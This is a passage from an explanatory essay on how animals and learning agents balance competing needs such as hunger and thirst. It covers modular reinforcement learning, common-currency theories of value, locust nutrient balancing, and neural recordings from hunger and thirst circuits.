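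The same thing can happen when meeting one need leaves the others available. Suppose an animal has food two steps to the north, water two steps to the east, a warm shelter two steps to the west and a wall to the south, and that reaching each place is worth 1. Walking into the wall uses up one step but leaves all three places as close as before, so their values add up to 3γ². Walking towards one place takes the animal further from the other two, so the values add up to γ + 2γ³. With γ at 0.9, the total is 2.43 for the wall and 2.36 for walking towards a place, so the animal walks into the wall forever. If it visited the three places in turn, it would earn about 1.88.

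Strong discounting prevents this. In the example with the wall, the problem disappears when γ is 0.5 or less, because reaching the first place then counts for more than the delay in reaching the others. Dulberg and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for both their agents. They chose this value because the single agent did best with it, but it may also have helped the modular agent by preventing this problem. The drawback is that a γ of 0.5 makes an agent short-sighted, since a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one.

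Laroche and colleagues saw both effects in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with fruit and two ghosts. With γ at 0.4, an agent made of separate Q-learners played almost perfectly. With γ at 0.9, it went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. When they added random noise to the rewards, the agent with γ at 0.4 could no longer detect distant fruit, because the noise masked the heavily discounted rewards.

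### Learning from what the agent actually does

Changing one term in the update rule fixes the problem. Each learner uses its value for the action the agent actually takes in the next state, instead of the best value there. This method is called Sarsa, after the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

The donkey then learns from standing still. If α is 1, its second step of staying lowers each learner's value for staying from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the total from 18 to 16.2. After six such updates the total is about 9.6, which is less than 10, so the donkey eats or drinks.

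Russell and Zimdars report that an agent whose learners all use Sarsa reaches the best possible policy for the sum of their rewards. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that predict the agent's joint choice, showing that the learners' separate values add up to exactly the value a single learner would have reached with the summed reward. Once it has finished learning, the repaired modular agent therefore makes the same choices as a single maximiser, apart from ties. Separate values can still affect how quickly it learns and what it discovers along the way.

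This proof requires every learner to know the full state, but much of the appeal of separate learners is that they don't have to. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 arrangements of rabbit, food and wolf. Separate learners for food and the wolf can each ignore the other's target and face only 25² = 625. But this also limits the repair, because a food learner that ignores the wolf can't predict when the rabbit will run away from its meal. Laroche and colleagues have no guarantee that learners will settle down in such cases, although theirs did in every trial and played Pac-Boy almost perfectly at a γ of 0.9.

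Each learner can instead calculate as if all later actions were random. This also prevents the donkey's problem, and van Seijen and colleagues' fruit collector did best with it. But it makes an agent too cautious near danger. A random walker would probably fall off a narrow bridge, so the agent won't cross one even when it could easily walk straight.

### Q-learning inside a governor

The defect applies to Slime Mold Time Mold's suggestion that each governor runs something like Q-learning. If the governors use the ordinary rule and look far enough ahead, a hungry, thirsty and cold animal may do nothing, because each governor values staying still as if it will choose the next action. The selector wouldn't prevent this, because staying still beats eating by 18 votes to 10 in the donkey's case, which easily meets any reasonable minimum vote and winning margin.

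Governors that evaluated actions only by their immediate effects would avoid the problem, but then the bladder governor could not vote against a drink before a long bus ride. It is better for the selector to send every governor the action it chose, so that the governors can learn from the animal's actual behaviour. Each governor would also need some information about the other errors, since these determine what the animal will do next. The governors would therefore be less independent than separate thermostats.

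Adding votes also requires the governors to use comparable units. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the rewards of the rabbit's wolf-avoiding learner by ten, the rabbit performed worse overall. The larger numbers added no information about wolves, but they outweighed the values for food. Simpkins and Isbell explain that, by a theorem from the study of voting, no rule for combining the learners' preferences over three or more actions can ignore their units and also meet a few other reasonable conditions, such as not letting one learner decide everything.

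Simpkins and Isbell add another learner that decides which of the others to follow in each situation. With this addition, the rabbit did equally well whatever units the wolf learner used. But the extra learner needs its own reward, which they set at 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for each uneventful step. The separate scales no longer matter because this single scale has replaced them. In an animal, evolution would have had to set either the relative sizes of the errors or the extra learner's reward.

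### Values that change with need

Most of the agents above learn from rewards whose size is fixed at the moment of learning. Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that an animal learns how much food and how much water to expect, and brings in its hunger and thirst only when it chooses. These separately learned values are called reward bases. The value of an option is then

hunger × value for food + thirst × value for water.

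Suppose an office worker has learned that the canteen is worth 8 for food and 2 for drink, while the common room with the coffee machine is worth 1 for food and 6 for drink. With a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 0.2, the canteen scores 8.4 and the common room 2.2. If her hunger falls to 0.2 and her thirst rises to 1, the canteen scores 3.6 and the common room 6.2. Her preference switches to the common room at once, without a new visit to either place. A modular agent like Dulberg and colleagues', by contrast, has to learn from experience how the value of water depends on its thirst, because thirst is an input to its networks.

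Millidge and colleagues say their model reproduces how some behaviour adapts immediately to a bodily state the animal has never been in. This fits the immediate changes in automatic responses to cues. It fits less well with the rats that had to taste a food while hungry before they would work harder for it, so reward bases probably can't account for everything an animal learns about food.

The formula also weights all future rewards by the animal's present need. A pool with ten drinks gets twice the value of a pool with five, even if the animal needs only three, and a traveller who isn't thirsty now sees no reason to pack water for the desert. The stored values can also become outdated. If an animal learned about an orchard while hungry and never went on to the stream behind it, the orchard will have a low value for water, and the animal may not think of going there when it becomes thirsty.

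Millidge and colleagues looked for signs of reward bases in dopamine neurons. The firing of these cells resembles the error term in a learning rule, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If the brain learns about food and water separately, some of these neurons should respond more to errors about food and others more to errors about water. The researchers reanalysed recordings from an experiment in which different signals predicted different kinds of reward. The neurons reflected how much the animal valued a reward overall, but they also varied along a gradient, with some responding most to signals for food and others to signals for fluids.

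The test used a small dataset recorded from a single primate. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary, and they knew of no other published study that had recorded dopamine neurons' responses to signals for distinct kinds of reward. A gradient could also have another cause, such as neurons that respond partly to the taste or texture an animal expects. Recording the same neurons while an animal is hungry and again while it is thirsty would be a stronger test, because it could show whether the food and water signals stay separate when the animal's preferences change.

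## Do animals and people compare their needs on one scale?

Animals and people systematically trade one need off against another, and experiments on rats suggest that some very different rewards are added together before the animal chooses. It is much less certain that the brain stores one number for each option and uses those numbers to choose, because other mechanisms would produce equally systematic choices.

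Researchers who believe in a single scale usually call it a common currency, but they disagree about what it measures. In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, Spurrett (2014) notes that the candidates range from pain and pleasure to biological fitness. Pleasure would have to be something inside the animal that causes its choices, while fitness is a standard an observer can use to judge those choices.

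### Many needs, one body

In *The Behavioural Final Common Path* (1975), the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal needs a common scale because all its needs share one body. They described motivation as a point in a space, with one axis for each thing that affects behaviour, such as hunger, thirst or the sight of food. Contour lines in this space join the points where the animal's tendency to do something is equally strong. A hungry animal looking at poor food and a well-fed one looking at excellent food may lie on the same contour for eating. The animal does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do, so a boundary in the space separates eating from drinking.

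In later work they asked where that boundary should lie if the harm from each deficit rises with its square. The best rule is then to multiply each deficit by how fast the animal can reduce it, and to serve the need with the larger product. Suppose an animal has a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 4, and can eat 1 unit a minute or drink 2. The product is 6 for eating and 8 for drinking, so it drinks. If food becomes easier to get and the animal can eat 2 units a minute, the product for eating rises to 12 and it eats. Sibly reported in 1975 that the feeding tendency of doves behaved roughly like such a product.

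Experiments like these can measure the rate at which an animal trades hunger against thirst, but they can't show that the animal represents either one as a number. If it chooses by comparing two products, such as 6 and 8, squaring them to get 36 and 64 would leave every choice the same. A brain that had learned only which side of the boundary it was on would also make the same choices.

### A scale outside the animal

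Natural selection provides a single scale for comparing an animal's actions, whether or not the animal has one itself. McNamara, Houston and Collins compare actions by reproductive value, roughly the number of descendants an animal in a given state is expected to leave. In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara include energy reserves, the risk of injury or death, and the rate of reproduction in one such comparison.

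The exchange rate between food and safety depends on a bird's energy reserves. Suppose a small bird on a winter afternoon can feed in the open, where a hawk has a 5% chance of catching it, or stay safely under cover. If the bird is thin, it has a 60% chance of surviving the night without more food and a 95% chance with it. Feeding gives it a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of survival, compared with 60% under cover, so it should feed. If the bird is fat, its chances are 97% without more food and 99% with it. Feeding gives it a 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, chance of survival, compared with 97% under cover, so it should stay there.

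The bird doesn't have to know any of these figures. A rule such as "feed in the open when reserves fall below a certain level" would do nearly as well, and selection would favour birds whose level was about right. Simon's organism, with its separate thresholds for food and water, could have evolved in the same way. So the theory predicts fairly consistent trade-offs whatever mechanism the animal uses to choose, and consistent trade-offs are therefore poor evidence about which mechanism that is.

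### Pleasure as the currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1991) complained that models of this kind never explain how the animal decides, and proposed that it does so by comparing pleasure. Moderate heat on the skin is pleasant to a chilled person, unpleasant to an overheated one, and has little effect either way at normal body temperature. A flavour that is pleasant during hunger becomes indifferent or unpleasant after a large meal. Cabanac coined the word alliesthesia for this dependence of pleasure on the state of the body. Because pleasure already reflects need, an animal could add up the pleasures and displeasures of each course of action and choose the one with the highest total, without knowing anything about its own blood sugar or temperature.

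He and J. LeBlanc tested this by putting two sensations in conflict. Volunteers in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h in a climatic chamber. On some days the experimenters imposed every combination of five temperatures, from 5 °C to 25 °C, and five slopes, from level to 24%. The volunteers separately rated how pleasant or unpleasant the temperature and the exercise were. Adding the two ratings for each combination gave a map of total pleasure. On other days the experimenters fixed either the temperature or the slope and let the volunteer adjust the other.

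The volunteers chose combinations in the pleasant parts of the map. One volunteer chose a treadmill slope of 23.5% when the air was at 10 °C, and an air temperature of 26 °C when the treadmill was level. Cabanac got similar results with mixtures of sugar and acid, where one person's choices matched the highest ratings in eight cases out of ten. In a third experiment, volunteers had to climb 300 metres on a treadmill, and their choices of speed and slope followed the sum of their chest and leg discomfort.

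Walking uphill warms the body, so even a person with one temperature loop and no sense of fatigue would ask for a steeper slope in colder air. The direction of the trade between cold and fatigue is therefore unsurprising. The more informative result is that ratings from one day predicted where people would settle on a different day. Still, the volunteers rated both sensations on one scale because an experimenter asked them to, and the experimenter added the ratings together. People may be able to put sensations on one scale when asked without doing so when they make choices.

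Rats can't rate their pleasure, so Cabanac and K. G. Johnson measured how much cold they would endure for tasty food. The rats lived in a warm shelter and ate between ten o'clock and noon. Once a week they could also get very tasty food at the end of a 16-metre zigzag maze. On test days, cold air at −15 °C blew through the maze, while ordinary food was freely available in the shelter. The rats ran out for short meals, rushed back to warm up, and ran out again. They ate up to half of that day's nourishment in the cold, and some got frostbite on their ears and tails. For less tasty food, they went out only once or twice and stayed for less time.

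In Cabanac's account, each rat compared two sums. If warmth is worth 2 and ordinary food 1, staying in the shelter is worth 3. If the cold is worth −3 and the tasty food 8, going out is worth 5, so the rat goes. If the tasty food were worth only 5, going out would be worth 2 and the rat would stay. But two competing control loops could also produce these trips. Appetite would send the rat out and getting colder would send it back, much as rising thirst makes an animal leave its food. Better food would then lead to more and longer trips without the rat adding anything up.

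The result raises another problem for the control-systems model. The rats had all the food they needed at home, so no shortage of energy drove them into the cold. Slime Mold Time Mold could reply that the tasty food satisfied several governors at once, as a hamburger does, but that explanation would need a separate test.

Cabanac says that situations with more than two conflicting motivations are very difficult to handle and remain to be explored. This gap matters more than he suggests, because the circular preferences among the orchard, the river and the burrow arose from three needs, and an experiment that compares only two needs can't reveal such a circle. He also suggests that apparently irrational choices might fit the theory if the experimenter controlled every variable and measured pleasure itself. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute with behaviour alone.

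### Adding sugar to electricity

Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, found a way to test whether rewards add without asking anyone for ratings. They used an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus to stimulate a bundle of nerve fibres, a reward that meets no need. This stimulation can be so effective that a rat will give up its only meal of the day for more, and the rat never seems to get enough.

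The experimenters made the sugar reward as similar to the electrical one as they could. When the rat touched one empty spout, a pump squirted a small amount of strong sugar solution into its mouth, and a tube drained the solution from its stomach so that the rat didn't fill up. When it touched the other spout, it got a train of electrical pulses. The number of pulses varied from trial to trial, while the sugar stayed the same.

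Without sugar on offer, one rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 electrical pulses. When sugar was available, it ignored trains of that strength and took the sugar. It liked the two about equally at 43 pulses and took the current when the trains were stronger. The rat must have compared the two in some way, because a simple rule such as "take the current whenever it is strong enough" can't explain why its threshold rose when it could have sugar instead.

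Shizgal and Conover then let the rat choose between sugar plus a 43-pulse train and a second train alone. The second train had to reach 68 pulses before the rat would choose it, compared with 48 when the alternative was sugar alone. So adding the current had made the sugar more attractive. Shizgal and Conover compare this to measuring a neutron and an electron together. A pan balance can add them because both have mass, but a voltmeter can't because a neutron has no charge. Likewise, if sugar and current add, they must share whatever property the rat is measuring.

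It is less clear that the values of the two rewards simply add. Sugar was worth about as much as a train of 43 pulses, but sugar and a 43-pulse train together were worth only about as much as a train of 63. If the values add, a 63-pulse train must be worth twice as much as a 43-pulse train. That could well be true, since value need not rise in proportion to the number of pulses. Otherwise, the package was worth less than the sum of its parts. Either way, the rats combined the two rewards, which they could not have done if they considered only one at a time.

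The next two experiments tested where needs affect the comparison. Conover, Woodside and Shizgal (1994), in *Effects of sodium depletion on competition and summation between rewarding effects*, used a diuretic to make rats short of salt. Weak salt water then competed much better against the current, and the two rewards added together, while the rats worked for the current alone as before. In the other experiment, Shizgal and Conover closed the stomach drain, so the rats kept the sugar solution they swallowed, about 30 millilitres in half an hour, which is a very large meal for a rat. By the end, the current alone was almost as rewarding as before, but one rat no longer preferred sugar plus current to the same current alone, and two others preferred the current without the sugar.

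Shizgal and Conover infer from this that the brain values rewards in two stages. In the first, the brain still keeps sweet and salty apart, so a shortage of salt can raise the value of salt water without affecting that of sugar. In the second, it places each reward on one scale. The current enters at this second stage, so a salt shortage or a full stomach can't change its value. *On the neural computation of utility: implications from studies of brain stimulation reward* develops the idea by proposing that the electrical signal carries information about a reward's rate, delay and intensity, but not its amount or kind.

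This is good evidence for a common scale in rats, at least for these rewards, and it also shows where the separate needs could act. It doesn't help much in deciding whether the rat stores values, because a selector that added votes from a salt governor and a sugar governor would also have a second stage, where stimulation from an electrode would act like extra votes. Shizgal and Conover also note that they had yet to check whether a salt shortage raises the value of salt water without raising that of sugar. None of these experiments gave rats a choice between sugar and salt water. If both are on one scale, a rat that values sugar at 43 pulses and salt water at 40 should choose the sugar. If it chose the salt water, that would suggest it has a separate way of comparing each pair of rewards.

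### Two appetites in a locust

Hunger itself may be several needs. Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer, biologists who study nutrition, gave young locusts artificial foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate. When locusts had two foods, one too high in protein and the other too high in carbohydrate, they ate enough of each to reach about the same totals of protein and carbohydrate, whichever pair they had. An animal with one general hunger for energy would have no reason to balance the two nutrients this way.

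The separation starts in the locust's mouthparts. Simpson and his colleagues found that a locust's taste receptors respond more strongly to amino acids, the building blocks of protein, when it is short of protein, and more strongly to sugar when it is short of carbohydrate. So in locusts, as in Shizgal and Conover's account of rats, each need changes the value of its own kind of food at an early stage.

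An animal probably has a limited number of appetites of this sort. Rolls (2016), in *Motivation Explained*, argues that animals don't have a built-in taste for every vitamin. An animal that lacks one may not pick the right food at first. If it happens to eat that food, it feels better some time later, associates the improvement with the taste and chooses the food in future. Many different shortages can then affect what the animal eats through one general signal of feeling better or worse.

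Separate appetites run into trouble when the only food available has the wrong balance. Take a locust that needs 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, and give it a food with twice as much carbohydrate as protein. It can't reach both targets, so it has to decide when to stop:

| Stopping point | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate target reached | 5 | 10 |
| Closest to both targets in a straight line | 6 | 12 |
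| Protein shortage equal to carbohydrate excess | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Protein target reached | 10 | 20 |

Raubenheimer and Simpson (2003), in *Nutrient balancing in grasshoppers*, found that on an unbalanced food, the migratory locust, which eats grasses, stops eating near the point closest to its target intake. The desert locust, which eats many kinds of plants, keeps eating until its shortage of one nutrient roughly equals its excess of the other. They suggest that an animal with a broad diet can tolerate the larger excess because its next plant may well be unbalanced in the opposite direction.

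Feeding data alone can't distinguish an animal that minimises a single distance from one with two separate appetites, because either model can produce both compromises. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula for the distance, the migratory locust has an exponent n of 2, and the desert locust has a very large n, which makes only the worst error count. In the two-appetite model, the protein appetite pushes the locust to keep eating and the carbohydrate appetite pushes it to stop. If each pushes in proportion to its current error, the locust eats until its excess of carbohydrate is as large as its shortage of protein, as the desert locust does. If each pushes in proportion to how much the next small mouthful changes its squared error, the carbohydrate appetite prevails sooner, because the food contains so much carbohydrate, and the locust stops at the point closest to its target, as the migratory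 locust does.

The locust results rule out completely independent appetites for protein and carbohydrate. Each row of the table implies how much extra carbohydrate the locusts will accept for a unit of protein, and they make this tradeoff consistently.

People compromise too, though not very evenly. In *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, Gosby and colleagues (2011) fed volunteers menus with 10%, 15% or 25% protein, disguised to seem alike. To keep their protein intake constant, the volunteers would have had to take in 50% more energy on the 10% menu than on the 15% one. They took in about 12% more, so they made up only part of the missing protein. On the 25% menu they ate about as much as on the 15% one and accepted the extra protein. Neither a single set point for protein nor a single count of calories describes this very well.

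### Value signals in the cortex

If the brain reduces different goods to one scale, some neurons might encode their value on that scale. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) looked for such neurons in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, its exchange rate was one to three. The researchers could then test whether any neuron's firing matched that rate.

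Many of the neurons responded to value. Some fired according to the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey chose it. Others fired according to the value of whatever the monkey chose, so they responded about the same to one drop of grape juice as to three drops of apple, which the monkey valued equally. A third group signalled which juice the monkey had chosen, whatever the amount. These responses didn't depend on which side the juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose. In a later experiment with three juices, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested whether the monkeys' relative values were consistent. If a monkey values one drop of juice A as much as two of B, and one of B as much as three of C, it should value one of A as much as six of C. The monkeys' choices fitted this pattern well.

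However, two juices mostly serve the same need. The monkeys were comparing drinks that relieve thirst and also supply some sugar, so these results don't show that animals compare food, water and warmth on one scale.

In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher asked volunteers who had gone without food and water to make risky choices for money, food and water. People who avoided risk with money also tended to avoid it with food and water. Brain scans showed activity related to the value of food mainly in the hypothalamus, and to the value of money mainly in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, followed the value of both food and money, on a scale that matched how people traded one for the other.

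Grabenhorst, Rolls and colleagues (2010) came closer to comparing one bodily need with another. In *A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards*, they had people taste flavours and feel warmth on the hand. Activity in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex rose with reported pleasantness along almost the same line for both. Cabanac's theory predicts something like this.

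Each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of cells, though, so a shared region need not contain shared cells. Food cells and warmth cells could sit side by side and use the same range of firing rates. Rolls thinks the brain works in roughly this way. He argues that evolution has scaled perhaps a hundred inborn rewards to a similar range, so that each wins at least some of the time, but that the brain never converts them into one general reward. Hunger has to raise the value of food without raising that of water, and an animal has to know which goal it is pursuing. If food scores 8 and water 6, the animal couldn't tell from the 8 alone that it should look for food.

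Part of this disagreement is about words. Rolls writes that rewards and punishers "provide a common currency" for selecting actions, but three sentences later he writes that the brain puts them on a common scale without converting them into a common currency. The experiments on rats with electrodes suggest a more substantial difference. The current had no taste and met no particular need, yet it added to the value of sugar and of salt water, which is easier to explain if the brain converts rewards into a common currency at some stage. Rolls could answer that rats are a poor guide to people. He argues that hunger changes rodents' taste and smell signals at a very early stage of processing, while people and monkeys keep the flavour of food separate from how rewarding it is. People who have eaten their fill of a food still find its flavour about as strong, but no longer enjoy it.

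### Choosing without stored values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) argue that the brain doesn't, by default, represent value as a quantity on a common scale and use it to choose. Their first reason is that researchers infer values from choices, and those values can fit the choices even if the brain doesn't represent them.

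They also doubt what the recordings show. A monkey expecting a large reward is probably more attentive, more aroused and readier to act than one expecting a small reward. A neuron whose activity follows any of these will also appear to follow value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad ruled out some possibilities, such as the direction of the eye movement, but it is difficult to rule out everything that changes with the reward an animal expects.

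Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose an animal at first visits an orchard and a pond equally often. After a visit that turns out better than usual, it becomes a little more likely to return to that place, and after a worse one, a little less likely. After a month it goes to the orchard 80% of the time. It has stored only a tendency to go there, though an observer would conclude that it values the orchard more.

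This matters when an animal faces a new choice. If it learned about the orchard and the pond in one valley and about two other places in another, it could use stored values to compare the orchard with all of them, but tendencies learned within each pair might not let it do so. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning at the cost of irrational preferences* (Bavard et al., 2018) reports a similar test in people. Participants learned to pick the better of two symbols, with some pairs paying up to a euro and others up to ten cents. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, participants tended to prefer the better symbol from a ten-cent pair to the worse symbol from a one-euro pair, although the second paid more on average.

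That is evidence against the brain recording what everything is worth on a fixed scale. It doesn't quite show that the brain stores no values, because people might store each option's value relative to its usual alternatives, which is how Bavard and colleagues explain their results.

Brain stimulation experiments provide direct evidence that value signals help to cause choices. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while they chose between juices. A weak current shifted the monkeys' choices in the directions the researchers predicted from its effect on the value of the offers. A strong current made the choices more erratic. Hayden and Niv could still say that the current strengthened a tendency to pick one juice, but they would then have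 to explain why the tendencies followed the exchange rates so closely. The experiment used only juices, so it doesn't show whether the same cells would settle a choice between a drink and a warm place.

In Hayden and Niv's proposal, an animal learns without storing values and needs no single scale when it chooses, but it seems to need one, or something very like it, when it learns. The animal in the two valleys has to register that a visit was "better than usual", and if some visits bring food and others water, both have to change its habits by suitable amounts.

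Recent work suggests that the brain learns from both reward and repetition. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) trained mice to move one way or the other depending on a sound. In one part of the striatum, dopamine signalled how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, regardless of reward, and this signal strengthened whatever the mouse repeatedly did in response to a given sound. According to their models and experiments, it couldn't teach the mice which movement earned a reward. A reward-based dopamine signal had to do that first, and the value-free signal then made the habit stable. Rolls likewise holds that after enough practice an animal responds to a familiar cue without being guided by the reward value of the result. An animal might therefore weigh food against water on one scale while a place is new to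 it, and later go to the stream every evening without comparing its needs.

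## What does the brain do when an animal is both hungry and thirsty?

When a mouse is both hungry and thirsty, separate groups of neurons signal the two needs, but neither group alone determines what the mouse does next. The choice depends on a pattern of activity across much of the brain. This pattern usually lasts for many choices in a row and changes partly by chance.

### One circuit for each need

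The best-known hunger neurons lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. They are called AgRP neurons after agouti-related peptide, a substance they release, and they become more active when an animal goes without food. The thirst neurons lie further forward. Those in the subfornical organ can sense the concentration of the blood directly, because this small structure lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the bloodstream. They connect to the median preoptic nucleus, which combines several signals about the body's water. *Selectively Inhibiting the Median Preoptic Nucleus Attenuates Angiotensin II and Hyperosmotic-Induced Drinking* (Marciante, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that inhibiting this nucleus in rats made them drink less after treatments that normally make rats thirsty.

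Researchers often use optogenetics to find out what such neurons do. They give the neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light from a thin fibre. For example, they can activate the hunger neurons of a mouse that has just eaten its fill.

Betley and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, found that mice avoid the activation of their AgRP hunger neurons and come to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibiting them. Mice also learned to avoid the activation of thirst neurons.

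In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive* (2017), Allen, DeNardo and colleagues found a single type of excitatory neuron in the median preoptic nucleus that responds to a shortage of water. Activating these neurons with light made mice drink and press a lever for water, and the mice pressed faster when the light flashed more frequently. Mice also learned to press a lever that gave no water and only turned the stimulation off. Allen told Medical Xpress (2017) that animals seem to drink to "feel less bad". According to *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, neurons of the subfornical organ have a similar effect through their connections to the median preoptic nucleus and a neighbouring site.

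These results fit Hull's idea that animals learn whatever behavior reduces a drive. They also show separate signals for hunger and thirst, as the control-systems model requires. But they are compatible with a single reward too, because in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a fall in either need also produces reward.

A young brain can apparently produce hunger without the AgRP neurons that normally drive it. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy these neurons, but mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally.

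### Set points and settling points

Byrnes could find no clear set point, comparator or error signal in AgRP neurons. In a note added in July 2026, he points to the term "settling point" and to a 2004 review by the psychologist Kent Berridge. A settling point is a level at which opposing influences happen to balance, like the water level in the basin with its plug out.

A settling point can be hard to tell from a set point. Suppose the firing of the hunger neurons equals 12 minus the animal's fat minus the fullness of its gut. Each day the animal eats that many units and burns 2. If its gut fullness averages 3, its fat settles at 7, because 12 − 7 − 3 = 2. If bulkier food keeps its gut fullness at 5, its fat settles at 5 instead.

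An engineer could call the 12 in this formula a set point, but it applies to fat and fullness together, not to fat alone. A loop with its own sensor and set point for fat would instead bring fat back to 7 on the bulky food, at least if its output kept building up for as long as fat was off its set point.

Real AgRP neurons have even more inputs than this, including blood sugar and taste, so Byrnes seems right that they don't hold any one variable at a set point. Thirst is closer to a thermostat because it mainly regulates the concentration of the blood. But the activity of thirst neurons doesn't depend only on how far that concentration is from normal.

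### Neurons that fall quiet early

In 2015 Zachary Knight's group recorded AgRP neurons in awake, freely moving mice. When a mouse was hungry, the activity of these neurons changed as soon as it detected food, before it had eaten any. *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior*, a review that describes this work, adds that the response depended on how appetising and rich in energy the food was. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes another group of neurons, which become active when a mouse smells food and reduce how much it then eats.

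Thirst neurons also quiet early. Zimmerman and colleagues (2016) found that drinking quiets those in the subfornical organ long before the water has restored the blood to normal. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* explains that these neurons combine signals from the mouth with information about the blood, which may be why animals drink during meals and why cooling the mouth relieves thirst. The neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, respond even before drinking begins. In *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, they responded when an experimenter put down a water bowl, and part of that response came through the same thirst circuit.

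This kind of anticipation is useful because swallowed water takes time to reach the blood. Suppose an animal needs 5 units of water and drinks 1 unit a minute, and each unit takes 10 minutes to reach the blood. If the animal drank until its blood was back to normal, it would stop after 15 minutes, having drunk three times as much as it needed. Thirst neurons can prevent this if their firing reflects the error that will remain once the swallowed water arrives. They can still be part of a control loop, but the loop has to predict the effect of water the animal has already drunk.

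AgRP neurons are harder to explain this way, because they quieten when a mouse finds food, before it has eaten any. If their firing drove eating directly, a hungry mouse would lose its appetite on reaching its meal. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated the neurons before food was available and then stopped. The mice still ate heavily when food arrived. After a single trial, they would also overeat a food that had been offered after the stimulation. Stimulating thirst neurons in advance had no such lasting effect. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) trace the effect in hunger to neuropeptide Y, which AgRP neurons also release.

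Activity in AgRP neurons is unpleasant in one set of experiments and makes food more rewarding in another. *Obesity*, a review of how the body regulates appetite and weight, suggests that the difference may depend on whether food is available. That seems plausible, and it would mean that hunger and thirst don't work by the same mechanism. Thirst motivates drinking largely through relief, while hunger causes a lasting change that makes food attractive even after the AgRP neurons are no longer active.

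### A mouse between two spouts

Most of these experiments studied one need at a time. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, let mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose between food and water. They held each mouse's head still, with a water spout and a liquid-food spout at equal distances from its mouth. One smell meant that both were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked first. A second smell, used on a third of the trials, meant that neither was available. Each reward was a tiny drop, so a mouse made hundreds of choices before it was full. The researchers salted the food so that it would do little for thirst and mice would ignore it once they were no longer hungry.

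Richman and colleagues found that mice that were both hungry and thirsty took food many times in a row, switched suddenly to water, stayed with water for a while and then switched back. This pattern didn't match any of the three simple rules the researchers considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the larger need, or choosing at random. Under the second rule, the mice would have alternated regularly once the two needs were equal.

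The lengths of these bouts were distributed as if the mouse had about a 6% chance of switching at each choice, however long the bout had already lasted. At that rate, the average bout would last about 16 choices, but about one in six would end within three choices and one in twelve would last more than 40.

The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice predicted the next one much better than its needs did. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and they generally repeated it more than 80% of the time even when the other need was larger. Mice that could move freely around a chamber, and had to cross it for every reward, also chose the same reward in long bouts before suddenly switching to the other.

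Part of the gap between needs and previous choices may come from how the researchers measured need. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it went on to drink before it stopped for the day. This estimate is reasonable but rough, and it assumes a mouse stops drinking only when it is no longer thirsty. A more accurate measure of thirst might predict choices better.

Artificial thirst made the role of chance clearer. The researchers activated neurons in the subfornical organ for ten seconds at a time while hungry mice were eating. The same stimulation in the same mouse sometimes led it to switch to water and sometimes did nothing. When mice did switch, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. The test used only two hungry mice, although each received many bursts of stimulation.

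### A state that comes before the choice

Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, using four probes that passed through parts of the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. They focused on the second before each smell, when the mouse didn't yet know whether it was about to get a choice.

In that second, about a fifth of the neurons already carried information about whether the mouse would next choose food or water. They were spread across many regions, though the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than the cortex. Together, the recorded neurons predicted the next choice with high accuracy. Their predictions were equally accurate after a trial without a reward, so they weren't just responding to the last thing the mouse had tasted. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less well.

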